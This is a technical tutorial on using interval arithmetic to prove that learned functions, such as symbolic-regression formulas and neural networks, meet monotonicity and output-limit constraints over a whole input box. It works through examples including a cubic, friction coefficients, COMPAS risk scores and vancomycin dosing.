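# Checking a learned function against constraints over a whole input domain with interval arithmetic

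## What the check proves and why sampled points cannot prove it

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Given the range of each input to a formula, it produces lower and upper limits on the result. It is best known for tracking rounding errors in computer calculations, but it can also check whether a function learned from data meets a requirement at every input within stated limits. For example, a predicted concentration should never be negative, and predicted fuel consumption should not fall as a car gets heavier. A function can fit the measurements closely and still violate these requirements, especially where measurements are few.

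Here, a learned function is a fixed formula whose form or constants came from fitting data. It always gives the same output for the same input. The check applies only to this formula, regardless of the data used to fit it.

Symbolic regression finds both the form of a formula and the numbers in it. The software combines operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithm and sine, searching for a short expression that fits the measurements. Most programs imitate evolution by keeping a population of candidate expressions, recombining parts of the better ones, altering some at random, and repeating the process. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) capped their candidates at 50 symbols, counting every operation, variable and constant. An engineer can write the resulting formula on one line and differentiate it by the ordinary rules of calculus.

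With a feedforward neural network, the designer chooses the form of the function in advance and training adjusts only the numbers in it. The inputs pass through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result, often max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. With a single such layer between input and output, the network is y = c + Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where x is the list of inputs, and training sets the numbers c, vⱼ and bⱼ and the lists of numbers wⱼ. Even a network with a million weights is a formula, so interval arithmetic applies to it in the same way.

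### Boxes, ranges and enclosures

The inputs being checked form a *box*, a set in which each variable ranges independently over its own closed interval. With two inputs, the box is a rectangle. The *output range* is the exact set of values that the function takes over the box. This range is often hard to find, so the check computes an *enclosure*, an interval that is certain to contain the output range but may be wider.

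*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) uses intervals to check a control program's outputs without running the program. In one small example, the program subtracts a target thickness between 5 and 15 mm from a current thickness between 5 and 110 mm. The difference is smallest at 5 − 15 = −10 and largest at 110 − 5 = 105, so every pair of thicknesses in these ranges gives a difference within [−10, 105].

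This guarantee extends to longer formulas by induction on their operations. *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (2026), a control-theory paper that bounds several expressions over whole rectangles of parameters, gives the argument. Every variable starts in its interval, and each operation's interval contains the true result whenever the operands lie in their intervals. The last interval therefore contains the expression's value at every point of the rectangle.

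Many requirements concern a function's slope rather than its value. The *partial derivative* of f with respect to an input xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes with the other inputs fixed. If it is zero or more throughout the box, the output never falls as xᵢ rises. Requiring this is a *monotonicity constraint*. Requirements on a function's values or derivatives over a domain are called *shape constraints*. The partial derivative of a formula is another formula, so interval arithmetic can enclose its values too.

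A check is *sound* if it never certifies a constraint which is in fact violated. Enclosures give soundness almost for free. If the lower limit of the enclosure of ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero or more, so is every value in the output range, because the enclosure contains them all. (On a computer this also requires rounding each limit outward.)

### What a clean sample leaves open

Testing a function at many inputs can show that it violates a constraint, but cannot prove that it satisfies the constraint over the whole domain. Martinek, Reuter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shape Constraints in Symbolic Regression Using Penalized Least Squares* that a constraint over a domain generally amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each point. A test covers only finitely many of them, so a function that passes may still violate the constraint between the tested points.

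The function x³ − 3x² + 2.9999x violates the requirement that it never decrease on [0, 2]. Its derivative, 3(x − 1)² − 0.0001, is negative when x is within about 0.0058 of 1, which is about 0.58% of the interval. If a tester draws 100 points uniformly at random, the chance that all of them miss this region is 0.9942¹⁰⁰, or about 56%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes roughly 800 points. Evenly spaced points can also miss the violation. A grid of 100 points that includes both ends misses it because the two middle points are about 0.0101 either side of 1. A grid of 101 points finds it because one point is at x = 1. The tester can't tell beforehand which grid will find the violation.

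The violation in this function is harmless because the function falls by less than a millionth in all, but a violation can be narrow and still be severe. *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) addresses fitted expressions that contain an asymptote, where a denominator reaches zero and the output goes to infinity. An asymptote can lie between two data points without affecting the fit at either, and later inputs that fall near it give extremely large errors.

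More inputs make the sampling problem much worse. Suppose that a function has eight inputs and that the violation fills one tenth of the range of each. The violation then occupies 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸ of the domain's volume, and a million uniform samples have only about a 1% chance of hitting it. A 50% chance takes about 69 million samples. Both the sample size and the number of inputs in this example are realistic. Kronberger and colleagues tested their finished models on a million points, and *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (Haider, 2022) includes a physics formula with nine inputs among its test problems.

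If n uniform random points all pass, the tester can still say with 95% confidence that violations fill less than about 3/n of the box. For a million points, that limit is three parts in a million, which is 300 times the share of the box that the eight-input violation fills, so the sample doesn't rule that violation out.

Instead of sampling blindly, a tester can search for violations by following the derivative downhill towards its lowest value. This is generally a good way to find them, and on the cubic above it would reach x = 1 in a few steps. But it cannot show that there are no violations, since the search may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. To rule out violations by search, the tester needs the derivative's true minimum over the whole domain. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021) note in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* that finding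 this minimum for a non-linear model is often NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

Interval arithmetic checks the whole interval without searching for a violation. Substituting [0, 2] for x in the derivative 3(x − 1)² − 0.0001 puts x − 1 in [−1, 1], its square in [0, 1], three times the square in [0, 3], and the whole expression in [−0.0001, 2.9999]. The lower limit is below zero, so the check does not certify the constraint, and evaluating the derivative at x = 1 confirms that the violation is real. If the last term is + 0.0001 instead, the function rises everywhere. The same steps then yield [0.0001, 3.0001], which proves the constraint at every point of [0, 2]. A random sample of 100 points would more often than not have found no violation in either function.

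The same difference matters in mathematics when a proof depends on computation. *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* (2026) states that a "numerical grid checks only its sampled points", then uses intervals to establish inequalities over entire domains.

### Optimistic and pessimistic checks

In work on shape constraints, a check at finitely many points is *optimistic* and a check by guaranteed bounds is *pessimistic*. An optimistic check can miss violations, while a pessimistic check can reject functions that satisfy the constraint, because the enclosure may be wider than the output range. Haider, De França and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression* that sampling underestimates the output range and interval arithmetic can overestimate it.

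Martinek and colleagues deliberately chose the optimistic approach of checking constraints at fixed points, because values there are easy to compute and to differentiate with respect to the model's parameters, as their fitting method requires. On one of their test problems, they enforced each constraint at just five points. This can steer a fit towards sensible shapes, but it cannot show that the finished model obeys the constraint over the whole domain.

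Each check gives one answer that a user can trust. Haider observes that a model rejected by an optimistic check really is invalid, and one accepted by a pessimistic check really is valid. Together, the checks allow three verdicts. A constraint is *certified* when the enclosure lies within the permitted limits, which proves that the constraint holds over the whole box. It is *refuted* when a known concrete input breaks it, and *undecided* otherwise.

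When an enclosure extends past the permitted limits, the verdict is "undecided", meaning only that this particular calculation did not produce a proof. Pennachin and colleagues give the example of 1/(1 + x·x) for x in [−2, 2]. Interval multiplication treats the two factors in x·x as if they could vary separately, so it allows for −2 times 2 and returns [−4, 4]. The enclosure of the denominator is then [−3, 5], which contains zero, so the enclosure of the quotient is infinite. But 1 + x² is never below 1, and the function stays between 0.2 and 1. **A failed certificate does not prove a violation**, and only a concrete input that violates the limits can change the verdict from "undecided" to "refuted". This holds even if the enclosure lies entirely outside the limits, although any point in the box will then serve as that input.

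This shortcoming is called incompleteness. A complete check could certify every constraint that holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes bound-based methods as sound but incomplete, with a "don't know" state when the bounds are too loose. *From Language Models to Control Policies* similarly reports a warning when its analysis cannot bound an output.

The annual competition for programs that verify neural networks scores all three verdicts. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a program earns 10 points for either proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes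 it. Under this scoring, a program should answer "unknown" unless its answer is very likely to be correct, which seems the right incentive for a tool meant to give guarantees.

### Where the method came from

In *Interval analysis*, Alefeld and Mayer (2000) begin their history of the subject with Archimedes, who enclosed π between polygons inside and outside a circle. Several people worked out rules for calculating with ranges before 1960, including R. C. Young, P. S. Dwyer, M. Warmus and T. Sunaga, all listed in Reliable Computing's *Early Papers on Interval Computations*. Sunaga's 1958 paper explained how to bound a rational function over an interval from the endpoints alone, but by Alefeld and Mayer's account it drew little attention until Ramon Moore published the first book on the subject, *Interval Analysis*, in 1966. Moore had come to the idea independently, and Hansen (2001), in *Publications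 Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*, dates it to the spring of 1958 and traces it through reports for the Lockheed company to a Stanford doctoral thesis in 1962.

*Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (Keijzer, 2003) introduced intervals to symbolic regression to deal with expressions that are undefined at some inputs because they divide by zero or take the logarithm of a negative number. Keijzer's system computed an enclosure of each candidate over the region spanned by the training data and rejected any candidate that might have an asymptote. It also rejected some harmless expressions, such as 1/(1 + x·x), but this loss is tolerable because the search can always generate another candidate.

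In 2021, Kronberger and colleagues extended the idea from checking whether an expression is defined to checking its shape. In experiments on 23 regression problems, they computed intervals that enclose the output and its partial derivatives, then compared these intervals with the constraints' limits. They took the input intervals from prior knowledge of the system rather than from the data, so a certificate could cover regions without measurements. *Learn and Verify* (2026) applies interval arithmetic to trained neural networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations.

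## Stating the constraint and choosing the input box

An interval calculation first needs the requirement written as an inequality and a box of inputs on which it must hold. The running example is f(x) = x³ − 3x² + 4x on [0, 2], with the requirements that f never decreases and that its output stays within [0, 5].

This function is simple enough to check by hand. Its derivative, 3x² − 6x + 4, equals 3(x − 1)² + 1, so it is never below 1. The function therefore increases from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 4, and both requirements hold. We can compare the bounds from interval arithmetic with this exact range. The upper limit of 5 is above the function's maximum, but the lower limit of 0 equals its minimum, so an enclosure that extends even slightly below 0 will leave undecided whether the function meets the lower limit.

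### From words to an inequality

Kronberger and colleagues write every constraint in one form:

s·Op(f)(x) − c ≤ 0 for every x in the box.

Op(f) is either f itself or a partial derivative of f with respect to one input. The sign s is 1 or −1, and c is a constant. Choosing s = −1 turns "at least" into "at most", so a program needs only one kind of comparison. The program encloses the left-hand side in an interval and certifies the constraint if the interval's upper limit is zero or less.

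| Requirement | Inequality | s | Op(f) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output never above u | f ≤ u | 1 | f | u |
| Output never below l | f ≥ l | −1 | f | −l |
| Never falls as xᵢ rises | ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 | −1 | ∂f/∂xᵢ | 0 |
| Never rises as xᵢ rises | ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ 0 | 1 | ∂f/∂xᵢ | 0 |
| Convex in xᵢ | ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ≥ 0 | −1 | ∂²f/∂xᵢ² | 0 |

For the running example's upper limit, s = 1 and c = 5, which gives f(x) − 5 ≤ 0. The left-hand side has a maximum of −1, at x = 2. For the non-decreasing constraint, s = −1, Op is the derivative and c = 0, which gives −(3x² − 6x + 4) ≤ 0. This left-hand side also has a maximum of −1, at x = 1.

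Sign conventions differ between papers. *ParamBoost* (2026), which fits models made of cubic pieces, multiplies the derivative by 1 for an increasing function and requires the product to be at least zero. In the form above, the same constraint has s = −1, so copying a sign from one convention to the other reverses the requirement.

Convexity in xᵢ means the slope in that direction never falls as xᵢ rises. This is weaker than joint convexity in all inputs. The function x·y is convex in each input separately, because its second derivatives in x and in y are both zero, but along the line y = −x it equals −x², which curves downwards. Joint convexity also depends on the mixed derivatives, which the general form leaves out.

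Monotonicity in several inputs reduces to single-input conditions. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) define it by comparing two points of a box that differ only in the chosen inputs. If none of those inputs is lower at the second point, the output must not be lower there either. For a differentiable function, this is equivalent to the partial derivative for each chosen input being at least zero throughout the box. Because a box lets each input move independently, one can go from the lower point to the higher by raising one input at a time without leaving the box, and the output doesn't fall at any step.

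The constraint has to be checked throughout the box, because varying one input at a time from a single point can miss violations. Consider x + y − 2.5xy with both inputs in [0, 1]. Starting from (0, 0), raising either input to 1 lifts the output from 0 to 1, but raising both drops it to −0.5. Plots of each input through (0, 0) would miss this drop, because ∂f/∂x = 1 − 2.5y is negative only when y exceeds 0.4. Liu and colleagues found a real case of this in a network that predicts reoffending. For one person in the data, the score satisfied the constraint when each of four inputs was varied separately, but it rose when several of them were lowered together.

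Some requirements, such as symmetry, don't fit the form. *SCRBenchmark* (Bachinger, Werth and colleagues, 2025) lists symmetry among the commonly studied constraints, along with monotonicity, convexity and concavity. A symmetry constraint, for example f(x, y) = f(y, x), equates values at two different points. An interval proof would need the enclosure of their difference to be exactly [0, 0], which will rarely happen.

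### Strict, non-strict and relaxed inequalities

Haider writes the increasing constraint as ∂f/∂x > 0, while Haider and colleagues write ∂f/∂x ≥ 0. The strict version rejects x³ on [−1, 1], which always increases but has zero slope at x = 0, while the non-strict version accepts every constant function. If the output must respond to the input, requiring a minimum slope m is clearer, which means setting s = −1 and c = −m. The running example meets this constraint for any m up to 1.

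Poursanidis, Link and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models*, suggest loosening the inequality where strict compliance isn't necessary by subtracting a small ε from its left-hand side. A non-decreasing constraint then permits slopes down to −ε, so the output can fall by at most ε times the width of the input's interval. With ε = 0.0001, the earlier function x³ − 3x² + 2.9999x would just pass on [0, 2]. That seems sensible for such a harmless violation, provided that the certificate states ε.

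### Two specifications: friction and reoffending

Engineers who develop clutches and brakes measure the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing the surfaces together. A test rig spins a disc at velocity v and engages it at pressure p while its temperature T varies. Bachinger and Kronberger (2022), in *Comparing Shape-Constrained Regression Algorithms for Data Validation*, give the experts' requirements for the dynamic coefficient, which applies while the surfaces slide. With each input scaled to [0, 1], they are:

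- 0 ≤ μ ≤ 1
- −0.01 ≤ ∂μ/∂v ≤ 0.01
- ∂μ/∂p ≤ 0 and ∂²μ/∂p² ≥ 0
- ∂μ/∂T ≤ 0 and ∂²μ/∂T² ≥ 0

In words, friction falls as pressure or temperature rises, more and more slowly in each case, and hardly depends on velocity. In the general form, these constraints become eight inequalities. For example, the velocity limits are ∂μ/∂v − 0.01 ≤ 0 and −∂μ/∂v − 0.01 ≤ 0.

Kronberger and colleagues had used a different velocity constraint for dynamic friction, requiring only that it never rise with velocity. A coefficient that falls steadily by 0.05 over the velocity range satisfies their constraint but violates the later one. One that rises steadily by 0.005 violates theirs but satisfies the later one. Stating the expert knowledge as "friction depends little on speed" rather than "friction does not rise with speed" therefore changes which functions pass the check. For static friction, which resists the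 start of sliding, they set constraints for pressure and temperature but not velocity.

The limits on slope also depend on the units. Kronberger and colleagues' box runs from −50 to 250 degrees, a width of 300. Scaling that interval to [0, 1] turns a slope of −0.001 per degree into −0.3. The scaling preserves the sign of a slope, so the monotonicity constraints stay the same, but any nonzero limit needs converting.

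The second specification concerns the COMPAS data, named after a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. The version that Liu and colleagues describe covers 6,172 people arrested in Florida. A model uses 13 features to predict the probability that a person will commit another crime within two years, which serves as a risk score. The score should not decrease as the number of prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours or other convictions increases. This gives four constraints ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0. The other nine features have no monotonicity constraint, but they still need intervals because each inequality must hold for every combination of feature values in the input box.

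Experts can get a specification wrong. Poursanidis and colleagues worked with an expert on milling, in which a rotating tool cuts metal. They showed the expert plots of a fitted model, turned the resulting comments into constraints, refitted the model and repeated the process. In the second round, the model had an unexpected shape along the friction coefficient of the tool's coating, which they traced to a conflict between the constraints and the data. They dropped the constraints on that input, reasoning that a single number didn't fully describe the coating's friction. An interval check could not have found this mistake, because it only tests whether the function satisfies the constraint.

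### How far the box should reach

The simplest box runs from the lowest to the highest value of each input in the data, as in Keijzer's system. Choosing it requires no expert knowledge, but it depends on which cases are in the sample. One faulty reading can widen it, and a defendant with more convictions than anyone in the COMPAS data would fall outside it.

A box based on prior knowledge has a clearer meaning. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verify a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Their box covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The drug concentration at the start of treatment must lie between zero and the safety limit. A doctor can see from these ranges that the guarantee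 does not cover a patient weighing 45 kg. Software that uses the network should also refuse or flag any input outside the box.

A box may extend past the data to keep the function sensible where it extrapolates. In most of their extrapolation tests, Haider and colleagues left the outer tenth at each end of every input's range out of the training data but applied the constraints to the whole range. With five inputs, the training region is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the box's volume. Outside that region, the constraints are the only direct information about the function. They can rule out absurd shapes there, but a function can satisfy all of them and still predict badly.

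Extending the box also makes the constraint harder to satisfy. On [0, 2.5], the running example still never decreases, but it reaches 6.875, which exceeds its upper limit. A certificate for one box also holds for every box inside it, and a counterexample in one box is also a counterexample for every box that contains it. It therefore makes sense to choose the largest box on which the inputs are plausible and the expert is willing to defend the constraint.

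Different constraints can have different boxes. The running example's second derivative is 6x − 6, so the function is convex on [1, 2] but not on [0, 2]. Haider and colleagues give each constraint its own domain. One of their test functions, 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴), must stay within [0, 2] for x and y between −5 and 5, but must decrease in x where x is negative and increase in x where x is positive.

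Adjoining boxes like these can lead us to reject a good fitted function because its turning point is slightly displaced. If the turning point lies at x = 0.01 instead of 0, the function is still falling just above zero and violates the constraint there. *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026) splits an input's range into lower, middle and upper intervals and can leave the middle one unrestricted. Leaving a narrow gap like this around the expected turning point avoids the problem.

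### Inputs that do not fill the box

Real inputs are often correlated, but a box contains every combination of values within the input ranges. The cars in Kronberger and colleagues' data have three to eight cylinders and engine displacements from 68 to 455 cubic inches. The box therefore includes an eight-cylinder car with a displacement of 68 cubic inches (about 1.1 litres).

These impossible combinations don't weaken a certificate, because the real inputs are still in the box. They can make a failure harder to interpret, though. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that counterexamples to requirements over all inputs often lie outside the data distribution and have little value. A counterexample still refutes the constraint as written, but someone has to judge whether such an input could occur.

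One remedy is to cover the realistic region with several smaller boxes, for example one for each number of cylinders with its own range of displacements. *VeriFlow* (2024) instead trains a second model to describe the data distribution and checks only inputs that are typical under it. This removes many irrelevant counterexamples, but the guarantee then depends on another learned model and may not cover rare inputs that do occur. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. For physical measurements with known ranges, a box slightly larger than needed is usually the better choice. For camera images, a box may be useless because no set of pixel ranges describes the images that contain a stop sign.

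The four COMPAS counts are whole numbers, but a network also accepts fractional inputs, such as 2.5 convictions. A derivative check covers those inputs too, so it is stricter than necessary. For example, x + sin(2πx) equals x at every whole number, so it rises by 1 from each whole number to the next, but its slope drops to about −5.3 in between. A certificate over the continuous interval still proves the requirement for whole numbers, but refuting the requirement takes two whole-number inputs where the higher count receives the lower score.

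Categorical inputs need separate treatment because a derivative with respect to a category has no meaning. A model usually represents three materials by three inputs, one set to 1 and the others to 0. Giving each input the interval [0, 1] would include parts that are half one material and half another. The tester should instead fix the inputs at the values for one material and check a separate box for each material. Poursanidis and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of three aluminium alloys, which let them require the cutting force to rise with the tool's feed for only two of the alloys.

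### Whether scaling and clipping belong to the function

Most learned functions are part of a larger calculation, in which software scales the raw inputs before the model and often converts the output afterwards. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the quantities in a problem and the numbers that a network processes. *Vehicle* (2024), a specification language, includes the scaling step in the specification, so that someone writing safety conditions for a car controller can use metres. Sirman and colleagues use Vehicle to combine the scaling with their network and state its properties in clinical units.

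Leaving a step out of the check can invalidate the certificate. In Haider and colleagues' experiments, one search method rescaled its models linearly after the check. At the highest noise level, 12.2% of its final models broke a constraint, compared with none from the method that rejected violating models. In the running example, multiplying the output by 1.5 raises the maximum from 4 to 6, above the limit of 5, and multiplying it by a negative number makes the function decrease.

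Clipping replaces any output below 0 with 0 and any output above 5 with 5. If clipping counts as part of the function, the output limits hold automatically, so certifying them gives no information about the unclipped model. A non-decreasing function stays non-decreasing after clipping, but a convex one may not stay convex, because it stops rising at the upper limit. The unclipped output is also worth checking against the limits, because clipping would change a predicted concentration of −40 to 0 and hide the model's fault.

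Clipping inputs to the box before they reach the model makes the certified output limits and monotonicity hold for any input. However, the vancomycin network would then treat a 45 kg patient as weighing 50 kg, so it may give the wrong dose even though the guarantee formally holds.

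## Bounding the output over the box

To check an output limit, a program needs an enclosure of the function's values over the box. Interval arithmetic produces one by evaluating the formula in the usual order, replacing each variable with an interval and each operation with an interval rule. The result is called the *natural interval extension* of the formula.

### Rules for single operations

Each rule gives the smallest interval that contains every result the ordinary operation can produce. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the rules are:

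| Operation | Resulting interval | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | [a + c, b + d] | none |
| x − y | [a − d, b − c] | none |
| x·y | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | none |
| x/y | [a, b]·[1/d, 1/c] | [c, d] excludes 0 |
| xⁿ, n odd | [aⁿ, bⁿ] | n positive |
| xⁿ, n even | from the smaller to the larger of aⁿ and bⁿ, but starting at 0 if [a, b] contains 0 | n positive |
| x⁻ⁿ | the rule for xⁿ, applied to [1/b, 1/a] | n positive, [a, b] excludes 0 |
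| exp x | [exp a, exp b] | none |
| log x | [log a, log b] | a > 0 |
| √x | [√a, √b] | a ≥ 0 |

Subtraction pairs opposite ends, because the smallest difference comes from the smallest x and the largest y.

Multiplying two intervals requires all four endpoint products because a negative factor reverses the order. For [−2, 3] times [−5, 4], the products are 10, −8, −15 and 12, so the result is [−15, 12]. Multiplying only the two lower ends and the two upper ends would give [10, 12], which leaves out products such as 0·0 = 0. Sainudiin and York, in *An Auto-validating Rejection Sampler*, prove that these four products are enough. If y is fixed, x·y steadily rises, falls or stays constant as x increases, so its extremes lie at the ends of x's interval. The same holds for y when x is fixed, so the extremes over the whole rectangle lie at its corners.

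Symbolic regression software uses the rule in this form. HeuristicLab computes the four products and takes their minimum and maximum, and *SEVerA* (2026) includes the rule among its axioms for verifying symbolic-regression programs.

The functions exp, log and √ are increasing, so evaluating them at the two ends of the input interval gives the exact range. This also works for max(0, z), because it never decreases. For a decreasing function such as exp(−y), the upper end of y gives the lower limit of the output.

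Some formulas have a variable in the exponent. The axioms in *SEVerA* include the fact that increasing p lowers xᵖ or leaves it unchanged when x is between 0 and 1, and raises it or leaves it unchanged when x is 1 or more. For positive x and p, xᵖ also rises with x, so its extremes lie at the corners again. With x in [0.5, 2] and p in [1, 3], the corner values are 0.5, 0.125, 2 and 8, so the range is [0.125, 8].

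Sine is harder because it rises and falls. It may reach its largest or smallest value inside the interval, so the program must check for peaks and troughs as well as evaluate the endpoints. Peaks, where the sine is 1, occur at π/2 + 2πk for every integer k. The interval [a, b] contains a peak exactly when an integer lies between (a − π/2)/(2π) and (b − π/2)/(2π), inclusive. Troughs occur at −π/2 + 2πk, and the test for them is similar.

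On the interval [1, 3], the sine is about 0.841 at 1 and 0.141 at 3. The test for a peak gives −0.09 and 0.23. The whole number 0 lies between them, so the interval contains a peak. The test for a trough gives 0.41 and 0.73, with no whole number between them. The range is therefore [0.141, 1]. A program that checked only the endpoints would return [0.141, 0.841] and could certify a false limit.

### Why squaring needs its own rule

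On [−1, 1], the even-power rule gives [0, 1] for x², which is the exact range. Computing x² as x · x gives [−1, 1] instead, because the multiplication rule treats the two factors as independent.

Repeated multiplication can also give loose bounds for odd powers. On [−1, 2], the power rule gives [−1, 8] for x³, while repeated multiplication gives [−2, 4] for x² and then [−4, 8] for x³.

The power rule also fixes the earlier example of 1/(1 + x·x) on [−2, 2], whose enclosure was infinite. Written as 1/(1 + x²), the formula has a denominator in [1, 5] and an exact enclosure of [0.2, 1]. Pennachin and colleagues gave their search program a separate squaring operation, but the program could still build x·x by multiplication. Converting repeated factors to powers before the check is therefore worthwhile.

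### From the leaves to the root

An expression tree shows the order in which to apply the rules. Its leaves are the variables and constants, each operation sits above its operands, and the final operation is the root. Sainudiin and York use x·sin((x − 3)/3) as an example. Suppose that x lies in [0, 6]:

1. The leaves are [0, 6] for x and [3, 3] for the constant 3.
2. The difference x − 3 lies in [−3, 3].
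3. Dividing by 3 gives [−1, 1].
4. This interval contains no peak or trough of the sine, so the sine lies in [−0.841, 0.841] to three decimals.
5. Multiplying by [0, 6] gives about [−5.05, 5.05].

The true range is about [−0.72, 5.05]. The function reaches the computed upper limit at x = 6, but it never comes near the computed lower limit, which would require x to be 6 in the first factor and 0 inside the sine at the same time.

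The *inclusion theorem*, also known as the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic, justifies this calculation. If every operation in the formula is defined on the intervals it receives, then the interval computed at the root contains f(x) for every point x in the box.

The proof applies the earlier induction argument to the tree. At any point x in the box, evaluating the formula with ordinary numbers gives each leaf a value in that leaf's interval. If an operation's operands have values u and v in their intervals U and V, then the rule's interval contains the result, because it contains the result for every pair of numbers from U and V. Repeating this step up the tree shows that the root's interval contains f(x).

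The proof requires each rule to return an interval that contains every possible result, but the interval doesn't have to be tight. A programmer can therefore use a loose rule for an awkward function and still have a sound check. A rule that returns too narrow an interval, such as the rule that evaluates sine only at the endpoints, can invalidate the result for any formula that uses it.

The second part of Sainudiin and York's version of the theorem, called inclusion isotony, is that shrinking the box gives an enclosure that lies inside the original one. Splitting a box therefore never gives worse bounds on the pieces than on the whole.

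The theorem applies to the formula as written, so x·x and x² can have different enclosures even though they compute the same function. Van Emden and Moa stress this distinction between expressions and functions in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*. They argue that earlier statements of the theorem did not properly define the function that an expression computes, and they supply a definition that also covers operations such as √x that are undefined for some inputs.

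### When the enclosure is exact

The interval rules treat the two operands of an operation as independent. They are independent if they share no variable, because each input in a box varies separately. Van Emden and Moa use this to prove that evaluating an expression on sets of values gives the exact result when each variable occurs only once. If every operation is also continuous on the values it receives, each of these sets is an interval, so interval arithmetic gives the exact output range.

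For example, if x is in [1, 3] and y is in [0, 1], the exponential in x·exp(−y) lies in [exp(−1), 1], or about [0.368, 1]. Multiplying by [1, 3] gives about [0.368, 3], which certifies that the output stays within a required range of [0.3, 3]. The function attains the lower limit of the enclosure at x = 1, y = 1 and the upper limit at x = 3, y = 0. If the required upper limit were 2.9, the enclosure would extend past it, and evaluating the function at x = 3, y = 0 would refute the constraint.

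Continuity matters because an interval cannot represent a gap. Let s(x) be −1 for negative x and 1 otherwise. On [−1, 1], s takes only the values −1 and 1, but the smallest interval containing both is [−1, 1]. Squaring that interval gives [0, 1], although s(x)² is always 1. The enclosure is too wide even though x occurs only once in the expression.

Interval arithmetic can give exact bounds even when a variable is repeated. For x³ + 4x on [0, 2], it gives the exact range [0, 16], because both terms are smallest at x = 0 and largest at x = 2.

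### The running example

The running example, x³ − 3x² + 4x on [0, 2], has three occurrences of x and a minus sign. The terms have these intervals:

- x³ lies in [0, 8].
- 3x² lies in 3·[0, 4] = [0, 12].
- 4x lies in [0, 8].

Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0 − 12, 8 − 0] = [−12, 8]. Adding the third gives **[−12, 16]**.

The true range is [0, 4], so the enclosure is seven times as wide as the true range. Its *excess width*, the difference between the two widths, is 28 − 4 = 24. The lower limit of −12 would require x to be 2 in the middle term and 0 in the other two.

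The output must stay within [0, 5]. In the general form, the upper limit is f(x) − 5 ≤ 0, and the left-hand side has the enclosure [−17, 11]. Proving the limit requires an upper bound of zero or less, so the proof fails. The lower limit is −f(x) ≤ 0, and its left-hand side has the enclosure [−16, 12], so that proof fails too. Searching for a counterexample cannot settle either limit because no input violates them, so both remain undecided.

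The calculation would still prove a looser requirement, such as an output between −20 and 20, and it rules out an output of 1,000 anywhere in the box. That may be enough for a coarse safety limit.

### Division by zero and logarithms of negative numbers

Unlike the operations covered so far, division is not defined everywhere on its input intervals if the denominator's interval contains zero. For y in [−1, 2], 1/y takes every value up to −1 and every value from 0.5 upwards, and the smallest single interval that contains both parts is the whole real line. If zero is an endpoint of the denominator's interval, one bound is still finite. For y in [0, 2], for example, 1/y lies in [0.5, ∞).

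A program can stop with an error at such a step, or it can ignore the inputs for which the operation is undefined and enclose the results for the rest. *Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic* (Revol, 2017) explains that the standard takes the second approach. The square root of [−1, 4] is then [0, 2], the square root of [−2, −1] is the empty set, and the logarithm of [−1, 4] is (−∞, log 4].

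This approach keeps a calculation going, but it can make an invalid function look acceptable. Suppose that √x − 1 must stay within [−1, 1] for x in [−1, 4]. The enclosure is [−1, 1], so a simple comparison passes, but the function has no real value for negative x. Revol uses the same function to show another false conclusion. The equation √x − 1 = x has no real solution, but the enclosure suggests that it does, because [−1, 1] lies inside [−1, 4] and a continuous function that maps an interval into itself must have a point where f(x) = x. That theorem doesn't apply because the function isn't defined on the whole interval.

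The standard therefore attaches a label, called a decoration, to each result. The best label, "com", means that the function is defined and continuous on a bounded box and that the computed interval is bounded. The next two, in descending order, are "dac", for defined and continuous, and "def", for defined. The label "trv" gives no information, and "ill" marks an invalid interval. A program that checks output limits should require "def" or better before it certifies anything. A "trv" label doesn't prove that the function is undefined somewhere, so the verdict is then undecided.

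Checking the final enclosure for an infinite limit cannot replace these labels, because the enclosure can be finite even when the formula is undefined somewhere in the box. For example, take 1/(1 + 1/x²) on [−2, 2]. Here x² lies in [0, 4], 1/x² in [0.25, ∞), and 1 + 1/x² in [1.25, ∞). The final enclosure is [0, 0.8], although the formula divides by zero at x = 0. The check does catch every pole, or asymptote, because no finite interval can contain the outputs near one.

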